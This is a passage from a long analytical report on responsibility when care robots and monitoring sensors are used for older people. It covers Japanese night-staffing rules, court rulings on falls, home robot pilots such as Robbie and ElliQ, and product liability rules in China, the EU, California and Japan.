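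In 2024 the ministry extended this to health facilities for older people, which mainly provide rehabilitation. According to the ministry's summary, the minimum fell from two night workers to 1.6, with at least one always present. Facilities with 40 or fewer residents could already use one night worker if they had an emergency contact system. Since the 1.6 is an average, a facility could have two workers for 60% of the required hours and one for the rest. In the invented home, the share of warnings that arrive when nobody is free would rise from one in eight to more than half whenever the second worker was absent. Long-term homes with 61 or more residents must keep at least two night workers on duty at all times.

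The ministry's notice of March 2024, which replaced the one from 2021, sets demanding conditions. Every room needs a sensor that detects residents leaving bed, and every night worker must carry a device that receives its alerts. Many of the other conditions address problems that the Norwegian homes discovered by accident:

| Problem in Norway | What the Japanese notice requires |
|---|---|
| Hardly any municipality assessed the risks beforehand | A trial of at least three months with normal staffing |
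| Cleaners and day staff disabled sensors | A check for faults at a set time every day, and regular checks with the manufacturer |
| The day shift had no training | Regular staff training, including lessons from near misses |
| People who did not work nights chose the settings | Night workers on the committee that oversees the system |
| Staff lost information when they stopped entering rooms | No blanket end to night rounds, and individual rounds according to each resident's condition |
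| The system failed when IT support was closed | Emergency staff who can arrive within about 30 minutes, but no technical support at night |

The last row is the weakest point because an extra carer can walk the corridors while the system is down but may not be able to restart it, and 30 minutes is a long time for someone to lie on the floor after a fall.

The health ministry's *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案*, a proposal for the 2024 revision, would allow assisted-living homes that use several technologies to employ 0.9 care and nursing staff for every three residents who need care. In November 2025 the ministry issued a new guideline on preventing and handling accidents in care homes, partly because care technology had advanced.

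### From the bedside to the committee

On ordinary night rounds, a carer who skips a two o'clock check on a resident has failed to do the job. Under the Japanese rule, a committee at the home assesses whether care is safe with the sensors and whether the night staff are coping. It must survey those staff about stress, breaks and overtime, and keep meeting at least every three months. If a resident falls in a room that the home had taken off the rounds, the home has to explain that decision.

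The regulator takes on some responsibility too. The prefecture or another local authority must check the committee's minutes before a home reduces its night staff, and it can ask for further documents. This puts its approval on record, but minutes are a poor way to find out whether a carer is exhausted. The ministry chose the figure of 1.6, so it should answer for whether that is enough. It has said it will study the effects on care and on workers. The 2024 revision also makes a similar committee compulsory for residential care services in general, after a three-year transition, according to slides published by Takatsuki city.

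The carer on duty still has to answer the alerts. A fatal fall that Kanuma city recorded at a health facility for older people suggests how little spare capacity there is even with two workers. One was on a break, and the other was helping a resident in the toilet when there was a noise. Staff found a second resident on the floor with both feet tangled in a wheelchair footrest. The second resident, who had cancer and had also fallen the day before, died two days later. The doctor told the family that the fall might have hastened the death. This resident could use the call button but tended not to because they didn't want to trouble the staff.

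The record does not mention a sensor. A sensor might have warned staff earlier, but the worker in the toilet would still have had to choose between two residents. If that worker had been the only person on duty, the staffing level would have caused any delay, and blaming the worker would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone. Night workers on the committee could object beforehand, but a manager could later point out that they had agreed to the arrangement.

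### Whether homes with robots employ fewer people

The best evidence on staffing is *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes. About 26% of the homes used robots, most often monitoring devices.

Comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because homes that cannot recruit may be keener to buy them. The team therefore compared homes across prefectures, some of which planned to subsidise many more robots per nursing home than others. These plans did not seem to depend on how hard it was to hire carers there. If homes in the generous prefectures had more robots and also more staff, the robots are a plausible cause of the extra staff.

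By this method, adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%. The whole increase was in part-time and other non-regular staff, with no significant change in the number of regular employees. Homes with robots were also about 26 percentage points less likely to report a problem keeping staff, a large effect given that only about a third of all homes reported one.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Ordinary comparisons with the same controls gave differences of only 3% to 8%. The paper reports that the number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, but its estimate is on a logarithmic scale and actually implies that the number nearly tripled. A few sensors or lifting aids are unlikely to cause such a large increase. The robot subsidies came from a larger fund for improving care, so prefectures with generous subsidies may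 also have helped homes in ways the controls missed.

The survey also did not record hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would be counted as having more staff even if the same number were on duty at any one time. The data are from 2017, before the ministry lowered the night minimum, so they cannot show what happened afterwards. They are evidence against the fear that robots had already been replacing carers, but they do not show that 1.6 people are enough at night.

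*What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots*, an earlier summary of the research from the World Economic Forum, reports that nurses' monthly wages fell modestly in homes that adopted robots. It suggests this may be because monitoring devices lightened night shifts or because more nurses had gone part-time.

Managers also seem more enthusiastic than workers. In a 2020 survey by Eggleston and colleagues, 72% of managers agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey they cite, 42% of workers who had used the devices said these reduced their psychological burden, and 32% said they visited residents' rooms less often.

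### Falls in court

Japanese courts have considered many falls in care homes and hospitals, but few rulings seem to involve sensors. A research project for the health ministry lists 55 cases, and only one of the summaries mentions a sensor. In that case, a resident of a long-term nursing home got up late at night to go to the toilet, fell and suffered bleeding around the brain. In February 2017, the Osaka District Court held that the operator had breached its duty to keep the resident safe by not installing a bed-exit sensor, and ordered it to pay damages.

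The Tokyo District Court reached the opposite result in May 2012. A short-stay resident had fallen while trying to get out of bed early in the morning and suffered a brain injury. The court found nothing inadequate about the home's staffing or equipment and dismissed the claim. Several other rulings in the list depended on whether the home could have foreseen the fall. Courts rejected claims where the resident had walked without trouble and neither relatives nor doctors had given a specific warning.

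None of the summaries describes a sensor that staff had switched off or ignored. If foreseeability matters this much, a home where this happened would probably be in a worse position than one without a sensor, because the alert was a warning. Installing sensors therefore protects a home only if it has enough staff to respond to the alerts.

Courts do not always accept as a defence that staff were busy elsewhere. In 2022, the Kobe District Court awarded about 5.32 million yen after an 87-year-old hospital patient with dementia fell. A nurse had taken him to the toilet and then left to help another patient who had called. The court held that the nurse could have foreseen the fall. Ten Japanese medical and care organisations objected to this and a similar ruling in November 2023. They argued that falls cannot be reduced to zero and that judges should consider the limits under which staff actually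 work. Some of these organisations represent facilities that might have to pay, but the Kobe case supports their point because the nurse, like the assistant in Mrs Berg's case, was needed in two places at once.

Individual carers can also be liable. In 2016, the Tokyo District Court ordered a carer and the employer jointly to pay about 17.5 million yen after a woman fell from a lift during a transfer from bed to wheelchair and died.

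A court may consider how a care provider accounts for a fall as well as the fall itself. In a 2006 ruling on a stroke patient who had repeatedly fallen from bed, the court criticised the hospital for not doing enough to prevent the falls and for not properly reporting and explaining them. It awarded two relatives 600,000 and 1.1 million yen, a small fraction of what they had sought.

Sensors make that kind of explanation easier to give because they record when each alert arrived. The call system on the Swiss ward also recorded when a nurse entered and left the room. Such a log could clear a carer who came at once, but it could also show that a carer took nine minutes without showing that two other residents needed help in that time. To judge the carer fairly, a court would also need the alerts from the other rooms and the night's staffing rota.

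## Robots in private homes and the part relatives play

When an older person has a robot at home and no paid carer is nearby, a relative often does the jobs that a nursing home divides among a manager, a technician and the night staff. The relative installs the robot, sets its rules, receives its alerts and decides when to overrule the older person. Relatives already get alerts from some medicine dispensers and from talking dolls like Hyodol, but a robot that moves around the home gives them more settings to choose and more ways to intervene.

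Most research on home robots has not focused on who is responsible when they fail. Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, reviewed 39 studies in which people used social robots for health or care in real homes. They found that researchers paid little attention to ethical and legal questions and included too few of the people affected in their project teams.

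### A German robot that relatives can drive

Home-care services in Germany visit clients one to three times a day, so those who live alone spend most of the day without a carer. A team led by the technical university in Ilmenau built a robot called MORPHIA to connect them with relatives and carers between visits.

*The MORPHIA Project* (Wengefeld, Schuetz and colleagues, 2022) describes MORPHIA, a tablet combined with a robot base. The researchers decided against giving people tablets alone because an older person has to understand a tablet, remember to charge it and hear it ring. When a call comes in, MORPHIA searches the home for the person. It also delivers messages, reminds people to take their medicine and carries meals or belongings from room to room. Relatives, friends and professional carers can drive it remotely, and an app lets them divide up tasks.

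Thirteen people with an average age of 76 tried the robot for a total of 41 weeks, about three weeks each, according to TU Ilmenau (2023). No technical experts were present, which the university says sets a new international standard. But the participants lived in residential facilities run by AWO, a German welfare organisation, and the facilities and carers took part in the test. AWO also recruited the participants and their relatives, and accompanied them throughout. The test would be much harder in a home where the nearest helper is a daughter two hours away.

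The university's announcement does not report how often the robot got stuck, lost its connection or needed a repair, so it is unclear how much work it took to keep MORPHIA running, or who did it. Wengefeld and colleagues tested the robot's robustness in the first round, in 2021, but only five people used it, for two weeks each.

The app could also stop everyone in a family from assuming that someone else has rung Mum, but only if each task is assigned to one named person.

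Remote driving also gives relatives a new way to cause harm. A son who steers a robot through his mother's flat from another city is moving a machine around a frail person he can see only through a camera. He may also see more than she would like. TU Ilmenau's announcement presents the remote control as a way for distant relatives to check on the home. The older person can call the robot with a button, but the announcement does not mention a way to refuse a relative who wants to drive it into the bedroom.

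### Robbie and the Marquis couple

Brenda and Brian Marquis live in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. Both are 59, younger than most people studied in this field. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. They could not find enough home care workers, and after their second service dog died, Brenda wrote to a robotics professor at the University of New Hampshire (UNH) to ask about robotic dogs.

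In *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, O'Brien (2026) describes Robbie, the robot they got instead. Robbie is a Stretch 4, a wheeled model that some people have compared to a coat rack. The university's laboratory runs the pilot with federal research money. Several times a day, Robbie comes out of the hallway, asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, and plays a workout video on its screen if he agrees. It also reminds him to eat, drink and take his medicine, and prompts him to wash when sensors show that he has entered the bathroom. The couple keep the full list of prompts on the wall.

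The Stretch 4 can fetch a water bottle and hold it while someone drinks through a straw. It costs nearly $30,000, about as much as five months of in-home help at the average cost UNH's researchers quote, but it cannot do most of what a home care worker does.

Brian says the robot "just really kind of set me free almost", because he no longer forgets to wash. Brenda says it saves her hours of work a day. She used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave Brian for long. Now she goes to the shop herself, or to a mahjong game, because "Robbie's gonna take care of him".

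While Brenda is at home, Robbie's prompts add to her care, and she will notice if one fails. When she goes out, the robot has to stand in for her, and it is much worse at that than at giving reminders. It can tell Brian that it is time for lunch, but its gripper is made for a water bottle and cannot lift him off the floor if he falls.

O'Brien does not name anyone who steps in if the robot fails while Brenda is out. When the project began, UNH (2021) described a plan in which a sensor would detect that nobody had moved the pill bottle and the robot would remind the patient aloud. After a few failed attempts, the robot would alert a remote human carer. In a household like this one, that carer would probably be the wife who has gone out. Unless a neighbour or a paid service had agreed to go round, the patient would have to wait for her to get home.

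The robot can also break down. In late 2025 the project's technical leader, Momotaz Begum, called it "a research prototype maintained by graduate students" and said the team still had to build up technical and customer support (Sanborn, 2025, *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*). *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, Downs's poster about two of the pilot families, lists the lack of round-the-clock technical support as a limitation. If Robbie stayed at its charging station one afternoon, Brian would get no reminders and might not notice.

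None of this makes it wrong for Brenda to go out. A nursing home can expect someone to be on duty at all times because its carers work in shifts, but a wife who lives with the person she cares for has no set time off. If a man in Brian's position came to harm while his wife was at the shops, it would be easy to blame her, but much of the responsibility would lie with whoever told her what the robot could safely do without her.

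### What the robot asks of a family

UNH's pilots involved five families, who used the robot for three to six months (Arthanat, 2025, *Feasibility of a Novel Socially Assistive Robot With Smart Sensing*). The team adapted it to each home. One man wanted a reminder to walk with his wife whenever the temperature rose above 65 degrees Fahrenheit (18°C). In another home, the husband was recovering from a hip fracture and sometimes tried to get out of bed at night, so the family needed an alert. His wife would presumably be the one to wake up and go to him, doing the work of a night carer in a nursing home without a colleague, a break or the next day off.

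Downs describes how the robot helped someone use a microwave. Standing in front of the microwave for longer than a set time counted as a sign of confusion. When motion sensors detected this, the robot drove over and played an instruction video made for that household. Somebody has to choose the time limit and make a new video if the family buys another microwave. The university could do this during the pilot. According to Find Trial's *Smart home robot to help people with Alzheimer's live safely at home*, the project also plans a simple training programme so that family carers or home health staff can set and adapt the robot themselves.

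Someone who knows the person's habits would then choose the settings. The Norwegian nursing homes got better results from their sensors when they let the night carers choose the settings, for much the same reason. But families may find this difficult for some time. Begum told Sanborn that every new participant brings new technical problems. *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging*, a paper on the same robot, reports that long-term use led to extensive changes in the system and in how the team deployed it. Engineers from the robot's manufacturer helped with the improvements. An ordinary buyer would not have a university department and the manufacturer's engineers available to help.

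Researchers call it a "dual burden" when a carer ends up looking after the robot as well as the person. One carer in Downs's study thought the benefits outweighed the work. Downs concludes that the robot reduced the burden on carers, especially in the second family, and that the carers found it rewarding to watch their relatives do more for themselves. The study is weak evidence of how most families would cope, because it covered two families recruited partly through the university's own research network, but it shows that the extra work can be worthwhile.

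A carer also wanted the robot to do more, explaining, "I think I'm functioning at a pretty high level now". She was apparently thinking of a time when she might not be. Downs sees the robot as particularly useful for couples in which the carer has slight cognitive decline, and suggests studying whether it could monitor the carer too. A carer's decline is a serious problem for a system that depends on a relative. In Nordic home care, a nurse is supposed to reassess whether a client can still manage a medicine dispenser, but nobody has the job of checking whether an 80-year-old wife can still manage her husband's robot.

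A robot that works by itself may still need a relative to help start its sessions. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) gave nine people with dementia a robot at home for a week. It led daily sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, a programme of mental exercises and conversation. Participants completed nearly half of the sessions, which is more than people usually manage when a relative leads them, but family members often helped to start the sessions and sometimes joined in. The robot did the part that needs training, and relatives got the person to sit down. This is an improvement for a tired carer, but someone with dementia who lives alone would have nobody to help them start.

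By September 2026, UNH (2026) was reporting that the robot had a positive effect on participants and carers, but still described its use in homes as testing.

### ElliQ in New York

ElliQ is a talking tabletop device with a screen, made by Intuition Robotics. New York State's Office for the Aging gives it free to older residents, many of them isolated. Relatives do not have to set it up alone. In a statement carried by Age in Place Tech, the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, credited local case managers and staff with explaining ElliQ to clients and helping with installations.

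The state's best-known claim is that the programme reduced loneliness by 95%. Greg Olsen, the office's acting director, gave this figure to WAMC (2023), a public radio station. The figure could instead mean that 95% of users felt somewhat less lonely, which would be a much smaller effect than a 95% fall in loneliness. It is also unclear how many people the figure covers. In August 2023, ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) described a pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers, but a month later Fortune (2023) reported that just over 300 people had received one of the 834 planned devices.

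The figures come from the agency that runs the programme and the company that sells the device. Intuition Robotics (2024) also reports that people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day, which suggests many of them liked it but does not measure health or safety. Independent evidence may come from Texas, where UTMB (2026), a university medical centre, was recruiting older people for a study of ElliQ in October 2026.

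Fortune reports that a widow named Elicati fell in her TV room and called out. Her ElliQ device detected her voice and phoned her neighbour, then her daughter, who lived in another state. Elicati was shaken but unhurt.

This is a good outcome, but it depended on ElliQ picking up her voice, just as a Hyodol doll has to pick up a shout. The choice of contacts mattered too, because a neighbour can come round with a key, whereas a daughter in another state can only ring someone else.

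It is hard to find a public statement from either the state or Intuition Robotics of what ElliQ will and will not do in an emergency. Families need one before they decide whether a parent can do without an alarm pendant. Without it, relatives may not know that they are expected to respond in an emergency until they get the call. The statement should cover whether the device can detect a fall by someone who cannot speak, whom it calls, and what happens when nobody answers.

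### What families and professionals think about imagined robots

Two research projects asked people directly how relatives should share responsibility with robots. Both collected opinions about scenarios rather than accounts of living with a robot.

In *Mensch, Roboter, KI?*, the eight Germans who nursed relatives at home gave complicated answers and drew on different everyday ideas of what is right. The study treats the handover of responsibility to machines as gradual, which fits the Marquis case fairly well. A family might start with a reminder to drink, add one for tablets, and later leave the person alone for an afternoon, without ever deciding that the robot should be in charge.

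*Robots and the Division of Healthcare Responsibilities* (Jenkins and Draper, 2014) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and Britain. Some groups consisted of older people, some of relatives and friends who provided care, and some of professional carers. Many participants came from the project's existing user panels, so they may have been more interested in robots than most people.

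The most useful scenario concerned Louis, a 75-year-old who plays online poker through his robot. He falls regularly, usually gets up by himself, and does not let the robot tell his family. Recently he lay on the floor for some time and developed a bladder infection, so his daughters-in-law had to do more for him. The family want to reprogramme the robot to block the poker and report the falls.

Professional carers tended to side with Louis about the poker, because nothing suggested that he lacked the mental capacity to decide. Some suspected that the family were protecting their inheritance, and one said that overprotective relatives behave "like tyrants". Some older participants were more sympathetic to the family and pointed out that children have to deal with a parent's debts. One older person called the robot "a weapon" in this kind of family struggle.

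*Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) reports that participants from all three kinds of group often thought Louis's sons should make the decisions, even though his daughters-in-law did as much of the caring. Some of their reasons were practical, such as the strength needed to lift him, but many simply thought that blood relatives should decide. A robot set up on this principle could take its rules from a son and send its alerts to his wife, who would have the task without the authority to change it.

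Participants also disagreed about who should see the robot's records. Older people and professionals worried more about relatives seeing health information than about professionals seeing it. This worry is reasonable, since doctors do not usually share a patient's records with family without consent. But a relative who has to respond to a blood pressure alert needs to know what the reading means. Jenkins and Draper add that professionals could use a robot to check up on relatives, for instance by having it report that someone has given the older person alcohol. Some professionals disliked the idea that it might monitor them too.

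### Whether a relative may overrule the older person

The best case for Louis is that the falls happen to him, in his own home, and he has the capacity to weigh the risk. He also usually gets up unaided. If every fall brings a worried relative to the door, he may walk less or start hiding things. In another scenario, a woman called Marie already misleads her nurse about how much she moves. Louis might also get rid of the robot, and then nobody would receive alerts.

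Small interventions can bother people too. One participant in the UNH pilots liked the idea of a daily reminder to wear the right shoes for a walk, but later found it intrusive because he felt he already knew how to do this. His relative might reasonably reply that the reminder is harmless and could prevent a broken hip, but someone who gets a dozen such reminders a day may well feel that he is no longer running his own life.

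The relatives' best argument is that Louis is not the only one who bears the risk. His daughters-in-law already brought him food, cleaned and did his laundry, and when he was ill they took turns staying with him during the day. One Dutch professional thought a family in this position could tell him they would stop caring for him if he refused the sensors. That is harsh, but it is more honest than secretly changing the settings. Relatives can also argue that an alert protects Louis's independence, because a long time on the floor could put him in a nursing home. Jenkins and Draper accept a version of this argument and hold that briefly limiting someone's autonomy can protect it in the longer term. Most participants in every kind of group, including the older people, either put safety ahead of autonomy or felt torn.

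The relatives have a stronger case for being told about falls that Louis cannot get up from than about falls in general. The robot could ask him whether he is all right and contact the family only if he has not got up after, say, ten minutes. Under UNH's plan for missed medicine, the patient likewise gets reminders before anyone else is alerted. Louis would keep most of his privacy, and his family would hear about the falls that matter most to them.

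This compromise does not help with Louis's poker. Jenkins and Draper regard gambling for fun as a trivial interest compared with a carer's interest in not inheriting debts. That would be fair if Louis were running up debts, but their scenario mentions none, and a family's fear of future debts is a weak reason to control how a competent man spends his evenings.

Dementia makes a relative's intervention easier to justify, because the person may no longer understand what turning off an alert means. Relatives should still try to work out what the person would have wanted, as the German Ethics Council recommends, and their own anxiety is poor evidence of that. Jenkins and Draper suggest letting older people decide in advance what happens to information about them and revisiting the decision at intervals. If someone has early dementia, there is good reason to discuss these choices with them when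 the robot arrives.

Whoever decides whether the alerts are on also takes on some responsibility for what happens next. If Louis understands the risk and turns off the alerts, his daughters-in-law do not deserve blame for missing a fall. If the family turn the alerts on against his wishes, they have to answer them, including at night. A son who insists on the alerts but leaves his wife to get up for them has not taken on that responsibility.

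## Who pays when a service robot injures someone

A family can decide among themselves who responds to an alert, but if a robot breaks someone's hip, somebody has to pay for the treatment. A court in southern China has ruled on a claim about a restaurant's delivery robot, and part of its reasoning would also apply to a nursing home.

### A child and a delivery robot in Chaozhou

In March 2024, a food-delivery robot knocked down a child under four who was running around a restaurant in Chaozhou, Guangdong province, leaving a cut on the child's left brow. The restaurant paid some of the medical costs and waived the meal bill, but it and the family could not agree on compensation, according to People's Daily's *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026).

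The family sued for a little over 10,000 yuan, arguing that the restaurant had no safety signs and too little protection around the robot. The restaurant asked the court to dismiss the claim, saying its staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch her child, and had gone with the family to hospital and paid bills there.

The court held that the restaurant had not proved that it met its duty to keep customers safe, and that the child's guardian had been careless in supervising the child. After weighing the fault on both sides, it ordered the restaurant to bear 50% of the loss.

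The restaurant lost partly because it could not prove that it had taken precautions. Staff may well have warned the mother several times, but a business that relies on spoken warnings needs a record or a witness the court believes. Xie Zefen, the judge in the case, later advised businesses to put up clear warning signs, plan the robot's routes sensibly, inspect it regularly, train staff and tell customers where it drives.

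As reported, the reasoning does not depend on whether the robot was defective, and the newspaper mentions no claim against its manufacturer. The small sum may help explain this, since an expert examination of the robot's sensors could easily cost more than the family was asking for. Such an examination would be more worthwhile after a more serious injury, such as a broken hip.

### What would differ in a nursing home

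The Chaozhou court divided the loss between the restaurant and the adult who should have been watching the child. A nursing home is usually responsible for supervising its residents, so if a resident with dementia walks into a robot's path, the home could hardly blame anyone else for poor supervision.

A nursing home also knows far more than a restaurant about the people near its robot. A restaurant cannot tell which child will start running, but a home has assessed how well each resident walks, sees and remembers. This makes a collision easier to foresee, and many of the Japanese claims about falls were also decided on whether the fall was foreseeable. Some of Judge Xie's advice would need adapting too, because a warning sign does little for a resident who cannot read it or remember it.

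Residents can still be partly at fault. A resident who understands the danger and blocks the robot for fun might lose some of his compensation. But a court has less reason to expect constant vigilance from residents than from restaurant customers, because residents live with the robot every day and cannot go elsewhere.

### What a claimant has to prove

The law professor Zheng Fei told People's Daily that responsibility cannot end with a machine. The injured person has to find a person or organisation to sue, usually in one of the following ways.

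Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. For example, a carer might park a robot across a doorway, or a manufacturer might release software without testing the robot near walking frames. The claimant has to identify what the defendant did wrong.

A care provider's duty of care is a more demanding version of the same idea. The home has agreed to look after the resident, often under a contract, so it must actively guard against foreseeable dangers. China's Civil Code imposes a similar duty on hotels, shopping centres and other businesses open to the public. The restaurant failed to prove it had met this duty.

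Product liability depends on whether the machine was safe, so the claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. But proving that a robot was defective can be just as hard.

| Claim | Usual defendant | What the claimant must prove | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone whose carelessness contributed | A careless act or omission, an injury, and a causal link between them | Witnesses, test reports, earlier complaints |
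| Breach of a care provider's duty | The nursing home or home care service | The home owed a duty, could foresee the danger and left out a reasonable precaution that would have helped | Care plan, staffing rota, training and maintenance records |
| Product liability | The manufacturer, sometimes the seller or importer | A defect, an injury, and a causal link between them | Robot logs, software versions, reports from other users |

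A claimant can often sue both the care home and the manufacturer. Suing both makes sense when each blames the other, because a claimant who sues only one might lose after a long case and have to start again.

### Why the robot's logs matter

A video of a collision may show where the robot was but not why it kept moving. Each possible cause points to a different defendant, and People's Daily lists several: the robot did not recognise a person, it received a wrong command, the surroundings were outside its operating limits, or someone operated it badly.

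An accident at a Shenzhen technology fair in 2016 shows how operator error and robot design can combine. A robot drove into a glass panel, and the broken glass cut a spectator's ankle. The organisers said that an exhibitor's employee had pressed the forward key instead of reverse. The manufacturer denied any quality problem but said that the robot's open face mask had switched off its obstacle sensors, and that the employee had not stopped it in time. The employee made a mistake, but it is still fair to ask why the robot could drive at all with its obstacle sensors off. A court that looked only at the key press would risk creating a moral crumple zone.

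After a collision in a nursing home, the most useful record would show the robot's speed, what its sensors detected, when it braked, which software version it was running and whether anyone was steering it remotely. Zheng points out that companies hold the operating logs and core technical data, which makes it hard for victims to prove cause and fault. The nursing home may not have the logs either.

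Manufacturers can also use the data in their own defence. Ji Xuehong, who researches the car industry, says in Liu Xi's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026) that if a driver fails to take over from an automated driving system in time, the carmaker can prove it from the vehicle's data. A robot maker could likewise use its logs to show that a carer ignored a warning. A company that is free to choose will presumably produce only the logs that help it, so courts need the power to demand all of them.

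### China's opinion of September 2026

On 7 September 2026, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), 24 articles of guidance for judges on disputes involving AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that this is a policy document to guide courts in applying existing statutes. It is not new law, but it carries considerable authority in practice.

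Under article 3, someone harmed by AI has to prove that the defendant was at fault, unless a statute provides for stricter liability. Judges should consider the setting, how autonomous and transparent the system is, its risks, what its developers and providers did to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. By these factors, the director in Mrs Berg's case, who had ignored two warnings, would probably be at fault.

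Article 9 applies the stricter rule to AI products, making the producer and seller liable under product liability law if a defect causes harm. In *规则转译*, the law professor Sun Haoliang (2026) reads this as covering AI with a physical body, such as a self-driving car, because it can injure people directly. To decide whether such a product is defective, a court should consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user has. On this reading, product liability covers a care robot that runs someone over, while someone harmed by a chatbot's bad advice would normally have to prove fault.

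Under Article 17, a party who cannot obtain evidence for reasons outside their control can ask the court to collect it, and the court can also do so on its own initiative when necessary. If a party holding documents or electronic data refuses to produce them without good reason, the court may accept the other side's claim that the material is unfavourable to the holder, as Cheng Zijiao's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) explains.

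The opinion is more specific about road accidents. Liu reports that courts can require carmakers, sellers and operators to hand over true and complete records of automated driving, as far as they are needed for the case. A resident injured by a robot would have to rely on the general rule, so the judge would have to work out which records exist and which matter.

Zhao reports that the court chose ordinary fault as the default partly to avoid discouraging innovation with excessive liability. But *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (People's Court Daily, 2026) reports that the court's judicial committee also wanted to curb developers' and providers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. Keeping product liability for physical machines is a reasonable compromise between these aims, since a frail person in a robot's way can do little to protect themselves.

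Some Chinese lawyers want to go further. Zheng suggests shifting some of the burden of proof to companies in highly technical cases where they hold most of the evidence. Zhang Li, another law professor, told People's Daily that humanoid robots should need an entry check, a safety assessment and accident reporting before they go into public places, including elder-care institutions. Accident reports would also help later claimants, whose lawyers could find out whether the same model had hit anyone else.

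### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so if a country misses the deadline, an injured resident would have to rely on the existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

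Which rules apply depends on when the robot went on the market, not when the accident happened. If a home bought its robot in 2025 and the robot injures someone in 2028, the 1985 rules normally apply. Most robots now in European homes will therefore stay under those rules until someone replaces them.

#### Defects and the people who use the product

The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after sale, and the specific needs of the people the product is intended for.

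That last factor could make a large difference in elder care. A robot that stops 20 cm from a person's shins may be safe enough in an office, but it might startle an unsteady 88-year-old into falling.

#### Getting hold of the evidence

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would be important if the robot's log were 40,000 lines of sensor readings.

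The claimant still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link, but a court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use.

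Where the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court also helps a claimant who shows that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the injury, by presuming the part that is too hard to prove. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, and compensation is not automatic. A claimant who can show only that they were injured near a robot would probably lose.

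#### Updates after the sale

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it put the product into circulation. This suited machines that changed little after they left the factory, but a care robot may get updated navigation software every few months.

The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software, updates or connected services under the manufacturer's control, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A nursing home that substantially modifies a robot without the manufacturer's involvement can become liable as a manufacturer. Fitting a tall drinks rack that makes the robot top-heavy might count as such a modification.

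#### What the directive leaves out

National law still governs claims that the nursing home was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and presume causation in some cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Depending on the country, a resident may therefore find it easier to get evidence about the robot from its manufacturer than evidence about staffing from the home.

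Safety rules also affect these claims, because breaking one can lead a court to presume a defect. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires machinery whose software performs a safety function to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. These records are meant for the authorities, but they should make it harder for a manufacturer to claim in court that no log exists. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

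### California and Japan

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a care home case, this rule would apply to both the robot's manufacturer and the home.

AB 316 does not make either of them liable, however. The claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground, and defendants can argue that they did not cause the injury, could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. A manufacturer could argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, but not that "the robot decided to turn left". The law is useful mainly because it keeps the argument on what people and companies did.

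Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 covers manufactured or processed movable goods. It does not cover software on its own, but faulty software inside a robot can make the robot defective. The Act is harder to apply to a monitoring service that runs entirely on a remote server, which could be a problem because Japan's care homes use so many monitoring systems.

### One injury under two sets of rules

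In a hypothetical case, Mrs Adler, who is 86, is walking to supper with a frame when a robot carrying trays comes round a corner, knocks her over and breaks her hip. Two weeks earlier, the manufacturer had installed an overnight update that made the robot brake later. The manual advises homes not to run the robot in busy corridors at mealtimes, but the manager ran it then anyway because that is when people need trays. Mrs Adler's loss comes to 100,000 in the local currency. At first, her daughter knows only that the robot hit her mother.

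#### In China

The daughter could first claim against the home for failing to keep her mother safe. The home would have to answer for its choice of route and its disregard of the manual, and after Chaozhou it would be wise to bring written proof of training and inspections. If a carer had made a mistake while operating the robot, the home would normally pay as the employer. Zhang told Legal Daily's *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026) that an employer can recover the money from staff only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This partly protects an overworked carer from becoming what Porter and colleagues call a liability sink.

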